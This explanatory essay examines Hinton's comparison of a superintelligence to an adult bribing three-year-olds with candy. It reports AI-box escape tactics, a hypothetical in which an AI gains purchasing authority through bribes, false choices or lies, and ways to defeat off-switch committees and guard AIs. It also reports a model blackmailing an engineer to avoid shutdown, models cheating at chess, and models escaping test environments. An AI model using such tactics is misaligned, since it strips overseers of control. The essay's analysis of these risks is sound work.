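# Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of superintelligence to an adult bribing three-year-olds with candy

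## What Hinton said, from 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, has several times compared humanity facing a superintelligent AI to a group of three-year-olds facing an adult. The adult could take charge of the children without force by offering them free candy. Hinton uses the comparison to argue that an AI much smarter than people could persuade them to give it control.

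Hinton gave the fullest version of the comparison in a February 2026 episode of StarTalk, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. One of the hosts had asked why people couldn't just unplug an AI that lied to them. Hinton answered that AI systems were already almost as good as a person at persuading and manipulating people, and would soon be better. Tyson said he used to think he could keep an AI locked in a box, until he imagined it telling him that it had a cure for a sick relative and only needed to get out to inform the doctors. If the story was convincing, he would open the box, whether or not it was true. "Exactly," said Hinton, and asked him to picture a kindergarten class of three-year-olds. "They're in charge, and you work for them." Hinton suggested that taking control from them would be quick. You would offer "Free candy for a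 week if you vote for me," and they would all agree.

In this version, the children start out with the power, because the adult works for them and needs their votes. They willingly give it up for a week of candy. They understand the terms of the trade but can't judge the worth of what they are giving up. Hinton then concluded that a system much smarter than people could persuade them not to turn it off, even if it could only talk.

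### Hinton and superintelligence

Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, and a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He spent about fifty years working on neural networks, programs that imitate networks of brain cells and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. When he began, most AI researchers thought that intelligence depended on logic and explicit rules. The National Academies' short profile *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) describes his view as close to scientific heresy at the time. In the 1980s he and his colleagues showed what could be done with backpropagation, a method that uses the error in a network's output to work out how each connection should change to make the error smaller. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, which beat all previous records in image recognition,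 and Google bought the company they had formed. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. In June 2025 he explained why on Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He said he wanted to retire because he was making more and more mistakes when he programmed, and he timed his departure so that he could talk freely about AI safety at an MIT Technology Review conference. He said Google had not tried to silence him and had even encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but he thought people who work for a big company censor themselves whether or not anyone asks them to.

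He had also changed his mind about artificial networks, which for decades he had assumed were a poor approximation of the brain. By early 2023 he suspected that they were the better design, mainly because they can be copied. Thousands of copies of one network can each train on different data and then average the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns what any one of them has learned. People have to share what they learn through language. Hinton told Bartlett that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information, whereas copies of a network can share trillions of bits a second. This difference is a large part of why he expects AI to far surpass people, and he takes a wide gap for granted in all his comparisons with children.

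Superintelligence usually means an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Hinton defined it in much the same way in the Bartlett interview. He guessed there that it would arrive in ten to twenty years, though he allowed that it might take fifty.

### Vegetables, house rules and a frog

Hinton was already comparing people to small children at EmTech Digital, the conference in the first week of May 2023 for which he timed his departure. He said AI systems would know how to manipulate people because they would have read every novel and all of Machiavelli, and if they were much smarter than people, nobody would notice them doing it. He compared a person in that position to a two-year-old whose parent asks whether it wants peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realize it could refuse both.

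The line about the vegetables appears in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a machine-made transcript. It mistranscribes "levers" as "Divas", so its general meaning is more reliable than its exact words. Brown covered the same talk for MIT's business school in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and quotes the remarks before and after the line about the vegetables but not the line itself.

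In this version, the parent offers no bribe and wins by reducing the options the child thinks it has. This is manipulation in the strict sense, influence that bypasses a person's judgement. It depends on the child not noticing, whereas the three-year-olds in the later story know they are getting candy.

Later in the session the interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, asked why engineers couldn't build in guard rails. Hinton again used a two-year-old as his example, this time one who dislikes some of the things its father does and makes rules for him. The father could probably work out how to live with the rules and still do what he wanted. The child fails because it can't foresee what a cleverer person will manage to do within its rules, not because it is persuaded of anything.

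Within days, Hinton was using a frog instead of a child. In an interview with the Guardian, he asked readers to imagine something that surpasses people in intelligence by as much as people surpass a frog, and that has read every book on manipulation and seen it in practice. The Technology Times text is a reworded repost, in which Hinton's "no objection" to what Google has done becomes "nothing against" it. A copy on a Korean blog, 원시 (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton 인공지능의 선구자,제프리 힌튼은 왜 인공지능을 두려워하는가?*, preserves the original byline, Alex Hern, and date, 5 May 2023.

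The frog comparison conveys the gap in intelligence, but a frog has no authority to hand over and couldn't understand an offer. An argument about persuasion needs a weaker party who can, which may be why Hinton returned to the comparison with children. He was still making the claim about persuasion that autumn, when Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, put it in a headline as a prediction that AI would use the skill to avoid being switched off.

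### The candy

By late January 2025, Hinton's comparison had changed from a single child to a group of three-year-olds, and it included candy. Heren, in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, quotes him as telling Andrew Marr on the British radio station LBC that it wouldn't be hard to "persuade a bunch of three year olds to cede power to you". You would just promise them free candy for a week. The exact day of the interview is uncertain. Université Paris 1's *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts it will take over the world* (2025), a handout for students, has 25 January in its heading, but its link to the programme ends in 30 January. Hinton may well have used the candy example earlier, since he gives many interviews.

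This version came thirteen months before the StarTalk one and contains most of it. The children hold power, and the adult wants it and offers them a week of candy in exchange. It lacks the vote and the idea that the adult works for the children.

Hinton said something like that second idea in his June 2025 interview on Diary of a CEO, though without the candy or the three-year-olds. He told Bartlett about a company with a very dumb chief executive, probably the son of the last one, who has a very smart assistant. He proposes things and she makes them work. In the good scenario he keeps feeling that he is in control, but in the bad one she starts to wonder what the company needs him for. What Hinton said on StarTalk is close to this story, but set in a kindergarten.

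Hinton's other images in that interview concern what the stronger party wants or how it treats the weaker one. Anyone who wants to know what life is like below the top intelligence, he said, should "ask a chicken". A tiger cub is adorable, but its owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill anyone once it has grown. A baby controls its mother, who is far smarter, because she can't bear to hear it cry. These images fit Hinton's theme with Bartlett, which was that nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people, so research should aim at making sure it never wants to. The candy comparison instead illustrates how a system that did want control might get it.

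### The version in the press

The most often repeated wording is a reporter's. On 12 August 2025, Hinton spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan wrote for CNN, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, that AI might one day control people as easily as "an adult can bribe 3-year-old with candy". Egan quotes Hinton directly throughout the story, but this sentence is Egan's own summary of Hinton's warning.

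Shibu (2025), who covered the speech for Entrepreneur, also paraphrased the comparison, slightly differently, as an adult getting a child to complete a task by promising it candy. Neither reporter quotes Hinton's sentence. Unless one borrowed from the other, their agreement is decent evidence that Hinton mentioned a three-year-old and candy, but it is no evidence that he used the word "bribe" or any other particular phrasing.

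The paraphrases lose a good part of Hinton's point. In his versions on LBC and StarTalk, the children are in power and give it away. In Egan's sentence, a single child has no power to give away, and the adult merely gets the child to behave as the adult likes. A reader who knows only the CNN wording would think Hinton was saying that AI could steer what people do. He actually made a stronger claim, that people could be induced to surrender their authority over the AI. "Bribe" also shifts the emphasis, since it suggests a corrupt payment, while Hinton's verb on LBC was "persuade". The conference talk became famous for a different idea, his proposal to build maternal instincts into AI.

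### From August to November 2026

Hinton returned to Ai4 in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton doubted people could keep control by "just outthinking them". In September he told the Atlantic that an AI much smarter than people would often take control simply because that is how to get things done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he told the Guardian that humans were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He used the phrase "alien beings" again in November, speaking to Kennedy (2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

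These reports don't mention the candy comparison. They are short accounts of longer conversations, though, and a reporter who had the alien comparison for a headline could easily have left out the candy. Hinton had also used the two together before, calling AI an "alien technology" in the same LBC interview in which he described offering three-year-olds a week of candy, so the alien comparison did not replace the candy one.

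Hinton compared humans to a child again in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he also said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him asking how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a far more intelligent system. He said it would be like asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. He was discussing training, in which developers have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards high ratings. Hinton warned that a system that gives answers people like might not be pursuing the goals the developers intended.

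In this version, the five-year-old is an inspector, and nobody offers the child anything. The adult is tough, while the one in the kindergarten only had to be generous. This version is closer to the May 2023 example of the father and his two-year-old's rules than to the candy story. It also assumes less about people. The candy story applies to AI only if people are roughly as easy to win over as toddlers, but this version applies even if they are hard to win over, as long as they can't follow what the system is doing or hold it to their instructions.

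## How the comparison argues that people would lose control

Hinton tells the kindergarten story in a few sentences and leaves most of the argument unstated. The rough reconstruction below also draws on the rest of the StarTalk conversation and his other interviews.

1. AI will become much smarter than people.
2. A much smarter AI will adopt getting more control as a subgoal, meaning a goal that helps it to achieve some other goal that people gave it.
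3. When one party is much smarter than another, it can easily influence what the other believes and does.
4. The AI can talk to the people who hold the off switch, meaning any means of shutting it down.
5. So holding the off switch does not secure control.

The toddler example supports the claim about influence because it is a familiar case in which a gap in intelligence seems to be enough for one side to influence the other. Anyone who has looked after three-year-olds will probably agree that the adult would win. If the gap explains the win, then a gap of the same size between an AI and adult humans should have the same effect. The example also supports the conclusion about the off switch, because the fourth premise adds only that the AI is in contact with the people it would have to influence.

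The story doesn't support the other premises. It starts with an adult and some three-year-olds, so it can't show that AI will ever be that far ahead of people. Hinton argues for that separately, based on how copies of a network share what they learn. In October 2025 he told the comedian Jon Stewart on a podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025) that most experts now expected AI to be much smarter than people within twenty years. He added that "nobody has any idea what's going to happen" and that people, including him, base these predictions on gut feeling.

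The story also assumes that the adult wants control, since "How long would it take you to get control?" is a question about someone who is already trying to get it. It also assumes that the adult can talk to the children. Whether an AI can talk to the people who might switch it off depends on how they run it, though an AI that nobody communicates with would be of little use.

An off switch is insecure if an AI could talk its holder out of using it, whether or not the AI tries. The argument therefore doesn't need the premise about subgoals to show that people could lose control. It needs that premise to show that they would, because the subgoal gives a reason to expect an AI to try. Doubts about AI motives affect how likely the loss of control is, and much less whether the off switch is a good safeguard.

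### Why an AI would seek control

At EmTech Digital in May 2023, Will Douglas Heaven suggested to Hinton that the argument seemed to need machines with motives of their own. Hinton called this a very good point. According to Coconote's transcript, he answered that evolution gave people goals they find very hard to turn off, such as avoiding injury, eating and reproducing. He mentioned the Shakers, a religious group who didn't believe in sex and who, by his account, have died out. He said that AI systems have no such goals built in because they did not evolve, and that maybe it would all be okay if people could put the right goals in.

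Hinton worried about the subgoals an AI would pursue on the way to its goal. A system that plans has to break its task into smaller ones. To arrange a trip, for example, an AI must first find out the dates, which is a harmless subgoal. But he expected that a system able to choose its own subgoals would quickly realize that "getting more control is a very good sub goal", because control helps with other goals.

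In this argument, an AI could seek power without enjoying it or resenting people. An AI looking for a cure for cancer would make faster progress with a bigger budget and fewer people able to overrule it, and so would an AI running a shipping company. Control is a useful subgoal for very different goals, so Hinton thinks he can predict that AIs will seek it even though he doesn't know what future systems will be asked to do.

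On StarTalk he described another subgoal of this kind, survival. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps on their own, very quickly develop it although nobody wires it into them. They can reason that they won't achieve anything if they cease to exist. Survival bears on the off switch more directly than control does, because it gives a system a reason to stop people from using the switch. Hinton had also become more definite since 2023, when he feared that someone would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to create subgoals and thought they almost had it. By 2026 he was describing systems that already created them.

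In his latest account, a September 2026 interview reported by Ma, Hinton addressed the objection that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant. He imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them.

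Hinton grants that more intelligence can keep an AI from misreading its instructions, but it doesn't remove the AI's tendency to seek control. A system that understands perfectly what people want may still be able to achieve it sooner by not waiting for their permission. Hinton said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people out of the way when that was essential to its mission. He thought people might be safer with an AI that put their well-being first, but said that today's systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have.

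### The person at the switch and the crowd at the Capitol

Stewart asked whether people should be so afraid of something they could destroy by unplugging it. Hinton said they should, because a much smarter AI could talk to "the guy who's in charge of unplugging it" and convince him that this would be a very bad idea.

The most direct version of the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with three-year-olds. An off switch does nothing until someone decides to use it. That decision depends on what the person believes about the AI, and much of that may well come from the AI itself, especially if it writes the reports on its own work.

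Hinton went straight on to a second example, telling Stewart that you could invade the US Capitol without going there if you were good at persuasion. He had made the same point in 2023 about "a building in Washington", and he made it again on StarTalk immediately after the candy comparison. He doesn't name an event in any of these interviews, but he is presumably thinking of 6 January 2021, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol after hearing him speak.

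The Capitol example, unlike the kindergarten, shows that words can cause a large physical event even when the speaker and the crowd are all adults with no great gap in intelligence between them. An AI without a body could act through people in the same way.

The Capitol example is weaker evidence than it looks that an AI could talk people out of switching it off. Someone who addresses millions of people needs only a tiny fraction of them to act, and it doesn't matter which ones. An AI facing shutdown would have to persuade the particular people with the authority to shut it down, who might be well prepared to refuse. The kindergarten comparison addresses this difference, because the teacher in Hinton's story wins over the whole class. It is meant to show that with a large enough gap in intelligence, an AI could persuade nearly everyone. Experiments are needed to find out how far today's systems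 are from that.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had argued long before Hinton that a superintelligence could gain power by persuading people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists social manipulation among them, along with abilities such as hacking and strategizing. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and influence what people do.

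Bostrom defined these powers relative to other agents, and Hinton's comparison also relies on relative skill. The teacher only has to be far more persuasive than a class of three-year-olds. Hinton expects AI to learn persuasion from human writing, while Bostrom considered that an AI might start with a different talent, such as AI research, and use it to build social skills for itself.

Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports Bostrom's view of keeping an AI in a "box" without internet access or robotic arms. He thought this could be useful early in development, but that a superintelligence might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out, since people are not secure systems. He advised shaping what the AI wants instead, and Hinton has since given much the same advice.

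In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried out the idea by playing a confined AI in private text chats with volunteers. Each chat lasted at least two hours, and the volunteers could decide beforehand never to release him. The first two both let him out, and he won one of three later games played for higher stakes. He regards such results as strictly anecdotal.

The closest parallel to Hinton's kindergarten is in *Life 3.0*, where the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) asks readers to imagine being the only person over the age of five to survive a disease. Kindergartners have locked this survivor in a prison cell, with instructions to help humanity flourish. The children veto anything that might lead to a breakout, so they won't bring power tools into the cell or let the prisoner out to show them how to plant food. The prisoner can only give instructions, and has to teach the children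 to read before writing them a to-do list. Tegmark bets that even a prisoner who wanted exactly what the children want would try to escape, because the children's meddling slows everything down.

In Tegmark's story, the prisoner seeks control because it serves the goal that the children set, whereas Hinton's teacher seeks it for no stated reason. Unlike Hinton's toddlers, who suspect nothing, Tegmark's children know that the adult may try to gain control and have taken precautions. This makes them harder to beat and puts them closer to the position of an AI company that has thought about the risk.

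Tegmark suggests several ways out of the cell. You could try to persuade a guard that your release would be better for everyone, or ask for a fishing rod, supposedly for a fishing lesson, and use it to lift the keys from a sleeping guard. He then tells a longer story in which an AI called Prometheus imitates an operator's dead wife and gets him to connect her old laptop to its terminal. He says its makers could have guarded against that by requiring two people to be present and allowing no communication except typing. But he doubts that this would be enough, because a system able to "offer people so much of what they craved" might win over a whole group. This is the same idea as Hinton's candy, and Tegmark described it more than seven years before the LBC interview.

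### Candy, vegetables and lies

The methods in these stories affect the people they are used on in different ways. Suppose an AI that orders stock for one of a company's warehouses asks the operator for authority to buy for all of them without anyone's approval.

The AI could promise the operator that if he gives it authority over buying, the company's costs will fall by a tenth and he will have his weekends free. These promises are the candy, and both are true. But he doesn't grasp that within a year or two the staff who know how to do the buying will have left, and the company won't be able to take the authority back without bringing its work to a stop. The AI needn't hide this. It could tell him plainly and he might still agree, much as a three-year-old would agree on hearing that the teacher will be in charge from now on.

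The AI could also ask him whether he would like to grant the access today or after Friday's audit, much as the parent asks whether the child wants peas or cauliflower. Neither choice lets him refuse, though the AI has told him nothing false. Or it could lie and report that a supplier will drop the company unless a large order goes out tonight, when the supplier has made no such threat.

A phone call to the supplier would expose the lie, and a rule that operators must always consider refusing would restore the missing option. Neither would protect an operator from an offer like the candy, because he already has true information and knows he can say no. He lacks the ability to judge what the authority will be worth later. Even an AI that had never deceived anyone could gain control this way, so honesty is desirable but would not be a sufficient safeguard.

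In Tyson's story about the locked box, the AI's offer to cure his sick relative is a bribe, like the candy, if the AI really has a cure. If it doesn't, the offer is a lie.

Hinton doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation when he talks about AI, and the distinction usually doesn't matter. But strictly speaking, only the lie and the missing option are manipulation. The candy works through the child's own poor judgement. It's fair to call that exploitation, since the adult knows the child is making a mistake and profits from it, but the adult hasn't deceived the child about the terms.

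### Giving up power for real benefits

If people could give up control without being deceived, they might also give it up without any AI scheming to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through steady improvements in AI, even if AI systems made no coordinated attempt to seize power.

They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because the institutions can't run without human work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most of that income no longer goes to workers, who then lose much of their power as consumers and strikers. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that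 its citizens are represented.

People can lose control in this way without anyone deciding that they should. A company lets AI choose its investments and suppliers because the AI chooses better and faster, and competitors that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Workers stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the AI harder to do without. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing, as if the children kept getting candy but never voted again. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs.

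As in the kindergarten, people in the gradual scenario hand over authority in return for a real benefit. But while the toddlers agree because they can't see what they are losing, a manager may see it clearly and go ahead anyway because a rival will do it otherwise. Better judgement wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since he and his rivals would need a way to hold back together. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion against such restraint.

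The gradual route therefore reaches a conclusion like Hinton's without his premises that an AI would seek control and be unusually persuasive. It could hold even if critics are right about AI motives, but for the same reason it is not evidence for the kindergarten argument. It also suggests that the off switch could fail in a different way, because people might keep a working switch for every system but come to depend on the systems too much to turn them off.

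*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That may not hold, because a society whose economy and government were breaking down might be unable to keep building better AI. This objection is strongest against scenarios in which AI wears a society down until it collapses, and weaker against the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy can keep growing after people have lost their say in it.

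## Objections to the comparison, and the replies

### Adults are not toddlers

One objection is that the people in charge of a superintelligence, unlike most three-year-olds, would know what power is, would be on their guard against being cheated, and could check what they were told with a colleague before agreeing to anything. This objection probably occurs to most people who hear the comparison, and it doesn't belong to any particular critic. Its strength depends on why small children are so easy to lead.

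Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and three of his students studied this in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010). An adult showed a three-year-old two coloured cups, hid a sticker under one, and said it was under the other. A child who found the sticker on the first try could keep it. The adult lied in all eight rounds. With a second group of children, the adult said nothing and put an arrow on the empty cup instead.

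All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to try the other cup, and found the sticker about five times out of eight, according to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*. Those who heard the lies found it 1.4 times on average. Nine of the 16 children in that group never found it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told*.

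Both groups were three years old and could have won with the same simple rule, so a lack of intelligence doesn't easily explain the difference. Jaswal thinks young children have a specific bias to believe what people say. The bias saves them the work of evaluating every statement, and it usually serves them well because parents mostly tell them things the parents believe. It may come from children's dependence on adults. *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of two- to five-year-olds, raises the similar possibility that young children can treat a statement as false but often fail to because they are trusting.

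This trust weakens early. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Most three-year-olds went by what the adult said, while four- and five-year-olds went by what they had seen. The adult in Hinton's comparison might therefore have a harder time persuading five-year-olds, even though the gap in intelligence would be nearly as wide.

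Other researchers have tested a situation closer to the candy bribe. Kang Lee, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, recalls in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that he once wondered whether a stranger could lure away his three-year-old with a promise of puppies and candy. He later helped Qinggong Li and colleagues run a field test with 240 children aged three to six at a Chinese kindergarten, published in 2020 as *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*. A researcher whom the child knew told the child to stay in the playground and not go anywhere with a stranger, then left the child alone there. A stranger then approached, gave correct or incorrect names for the child's mother and teacher, and suggested that they go and get a gift together.

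The Association for Psychological Science's *Stranger Danger* reports that 80% of the three- and four-year-olds left with a female stranger who got the names right, and 73% left with one who got them wrong. Among the five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 77% and 44%. About half of the children refused to go with a man, regardless of what he knew.

The older children were better at noticing when a stranger got names wrong, but this hardly helped them against a stranger who made no mistakes. This somewhat supports Hinton's comparison, since a superintelligence would presumably not make such mistakes.

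Children can also learn to resist. Poche, Yoder and Miltenberger (1988), in *Teaching Self-Protection to Children Using Television Techniques*, sent adults to entice 74 kindergarten and first-grade children near their schools and homes. Three-quarters of the untrained children immediately agreed to go with them. A standard safety programme worked for fewer than half of the children who took it, but a video combined with practice in how to respond was highly effective. The training seems to last, at least for a while. *Behavioral Skills Training in Portuguese Children With School Failure Problems* describes a study in which Johnson and colleagues trained 13 preschoolers individually, and all of them still had the skills two weeks and a month later. Fryer, Kraizer and Miyoski (1987), in *Measuring Children's Retention of Skills to Resist Stranger Abduction*, report that every retested child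 who had resisted a stranger did so again six months later, though only 30% of the original 44 children were retested.

Small children might be easy to lead because they are less intelligent than adults, lack experience, or depend on adults and have learned to trust them. The training studies suggest that inexperience matters a lot, since a video is unlikely to have made anyone much more intelligent. The sticker experiment points to trust. *Theory-of-mind training improves children’s resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) provides the best evidence that intelligence matters. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Among 121 children aged three to five, Li et al. found that those who were better at it were less likely to go with a stranger. They then trained 47 three-year-olds in it, which made the children less vulnerable. But most adults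 already have this ability, and they don't lose it when an AI gets smarter.

The kindergarten teacher is more intelligent than the children, but also benefits from their inexperience and trust. Of these three advantages, only the difference in intelligence clearly grows as AI becomes more capable, so the comparison exaggerates how easily an AI could win people over.

Hinton doesn't seem to have answered this objection in any detail, but a defender could say that adults are inexperienced too, since nobody has ever dealt with a superintelligence. The trained children faced a stranger who made a familiar kind of offer, and no one tested them against an adult who had studied the training and had a month to get around it. People may also come to depend on AI for reasons that have little to do with how clever it is.

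In a December 2025 interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton gave an example of how this could happen. An AI tells the person in charge of the off switch that using it will stop the electricity and the world will starve. A sceptical adult, unlike a toddler, would want to check this. But if people have let the AI run the power grid, the claim could well be true, and checking it would only give the adult a better reason to leave the AI on.

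### Humanity is not one classroom

Another objection to the kindergarten comparison is that the teacher has to win only one vote in one room, while human power is spread across governments, courts, companies and armies, many of which distrust each other. People can also use some AI systems to watch others. This objection also has no obvious proponent, so what follows develops the argument rather than summarizing anyone's published view.

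How well people are protected by dividing authority depends on how they divide it. Suppose that five people look after an off switch and that an AI has an even chance of talking any one of them out of using it. If each of them can use it alone, the AI has to win over all five, which it will do about 3% of the time. If all five have to agree before using it, the AI has to win over only one, which it will do about 97% of the time. A committee that must be unanimous is therefore worse than a single guard. For decisions that give an AI more access, requiring everyone to agree is the safer rule, because the AI then has to persuade all of them.

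These figures assume that the five people make up their minds independently. In practice they would talk to each other, and an argument that convinced one might convince them all. The protection also shrinks quickly as the persuader improves. An AI with a 99% chance of winning over each person would win over all five about 95% of the time. So dividing authority works well against an AI that persuades people fairly often, but poorly against the kind Hinton has in mind. A company that lets any of five employees shut down its main product will also have to put up with some false alarms.

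The AI may also not need the committee's approval. One engineer with the right password could give it internet access, and a large organization has many engineers. The rules would forbid this, but rules work partly because people expect to get caught breaking them, and an AI could help the engineer avoid detection.

Using AI systems as guards would remove some of the human weaknesses, and Hinton thinks people will have to do this. At the DiscoveryX conference in Toronto, he said that only AIs that care about people "are going to protect us from rogue AIs", as BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports. But the guards also need to be trustworthy. If they are as capable as the system they watch, people have the same reasons to worry about them, and if they are much less capable, the system might fool them. The guards might also cooperate with the system. According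 to Constantin, Hinton told the Guardian that people had dismissed rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, and that it had since happened.

Simple guards avoid part of this difficulty. A program that rejects every request for internet access can't be persuaded, because it doesn't understand arguments. But somebody has the authority to change the program, and the AI could try to persuade that person.

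Hinton thinks institutions can help. In October 2026 he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined hundreds of other scientists in signing an open letter. The signatories want a global organization to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to keep a register of failures, Constantin reports. Hinton also told Zhao that governments would cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, since none of them wants one. He suggested each country could have a research institute with access to its smartest AI. The institutes could share methods for making AI not want to take over, without revealing how their countries' best systems work.

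Hinton doubts that institutions would have time to learn. Air travel became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators then changed the rules. But with AI, Hinton told the Guardian, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." A register of containment failures would help, because people could learn from small failures before a large one.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to rule?

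Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the comparison because he doesn't think a very intelligent machine would want to take charge in the first place. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* summarizes his view as the claim that there is no evidence that intelligence comes with a desire for dominance or self-preservation. Everyday life offers some support for this, since most brilliant mathematicians show little interest in governing anyone and many people who govern are not especially brilliant.

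Hinton can accept all of this because he expects an AI to seek control as a subgoal, whether or not it has any drive for power. The two men disagree about whether designers can stop a capable system from seeking control.

Hinton's favourite piece of evidence is a test in which an AI model learned that an engineer might turn it off, saw emails suggesting that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Hinton told Zhao that the model did this "spontaneously", which is fair in that nobody told it to. But whoever wrote the scenario gave the model both a threat of shutdown and material for blackmail, so the test shows what a model may do in that situation but little about how often the situation would arise.

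A less dramatic example fits his argument better. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) mentions a study in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files or using another chess program to choose their moves. A wish to dominate would be an odd explanation for this, since breaking the rules was a way to win.

LeCun's answer is a design he calls objective-driven AI. Its builders would wire the system so that it could act only to achieve the objectives people gave it, and only within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that these guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

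The first part of this design doesn't address Hinton's worry, since an AI that takes control to finish its task is acting to achieve its objective. The guardrails alone would have to prevent that. A rule about kitchen knives is easy to state and fairly easy to test, but it's much harder to write a rule against talking people into giving up control, because a useful AI has to tell people things that affect their decisions, including decisions about how much to rely on it. LeCun could reply that the broader guardrail of subservience is meant to cover this. He and Hinton disagree about whether engineers can build subservience into a system much smarter than they are, and neither can yet point to such a system.

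### The baby and its mother

Hinton himself gives an example that doesn't fit his comparison well. If a baby can control its mother, then a wide gap in intelligence doesn't always put the more intelligent party in charge. He told Zhao that this was the only example he knew of much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent ones.

It is hard to find other examples of a less intelligent party controlling a much more intelligent one. Shareholders who know nothing about engineering can dismiss a company's engineers, but both groups are human, and the law backs the shareholders. Pets may be a better candidate. LeCun points out that people and many other species tend to protect and befriend helpless creatures of other kinds, even ones they might otherwise eat. But while a cat can get its owner out of bed, the owner still decides whether to have it neutered and when to have it put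 down.

A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed and comfort it, but it can't stop her from moving to another country or having it vaccinated. The control that matters for AI is the ability to correct, restrain or switch off the stronger party. The baby has none of that control, and it does well because its mother cares about it.

Hinton wants people to aim for that position. His maternal instincts proposal, which he presented at Ai4 in August 2025, is to build AI that cares more about people than about itself. He told Zhao that evolution did a lot of work to make mothers care. A mother's hormones, for example, reward her for being kind to her baby. He expects that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code to remove any such concern but wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off because they know the baby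 would suffer.

Hinton says "most" about the AI mothers as well, and he relies on other AI mothers to keep a rogue one under control. According to Egan, he admitted at Ai4 that he didn't know how to do any of this technically. In Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

LeCun welcomed Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. He thinks hard-coded objectives and guardrails would play the role in AI that instincts and drives play in animals. Both men want AI to have empathy, but LeCun also wants it to be subservient, and Hinton made his proposal because he thinks keeping a superintelligence subservient won't work.

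Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, objected to this, telling CNN that it was "the wrong way to frame it" and that nobody should have to give up their dignity. She wants AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, briefly chief executive of OpenAI and now head of an AI alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. Hinton would probably reply that dignity and collaboration are fine aims, but that a much smarter party decides how long they last.

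Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent. She argues that it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and that it makes the mother responsible for a danger that a few privileged people created. She prefers governance and accountability.

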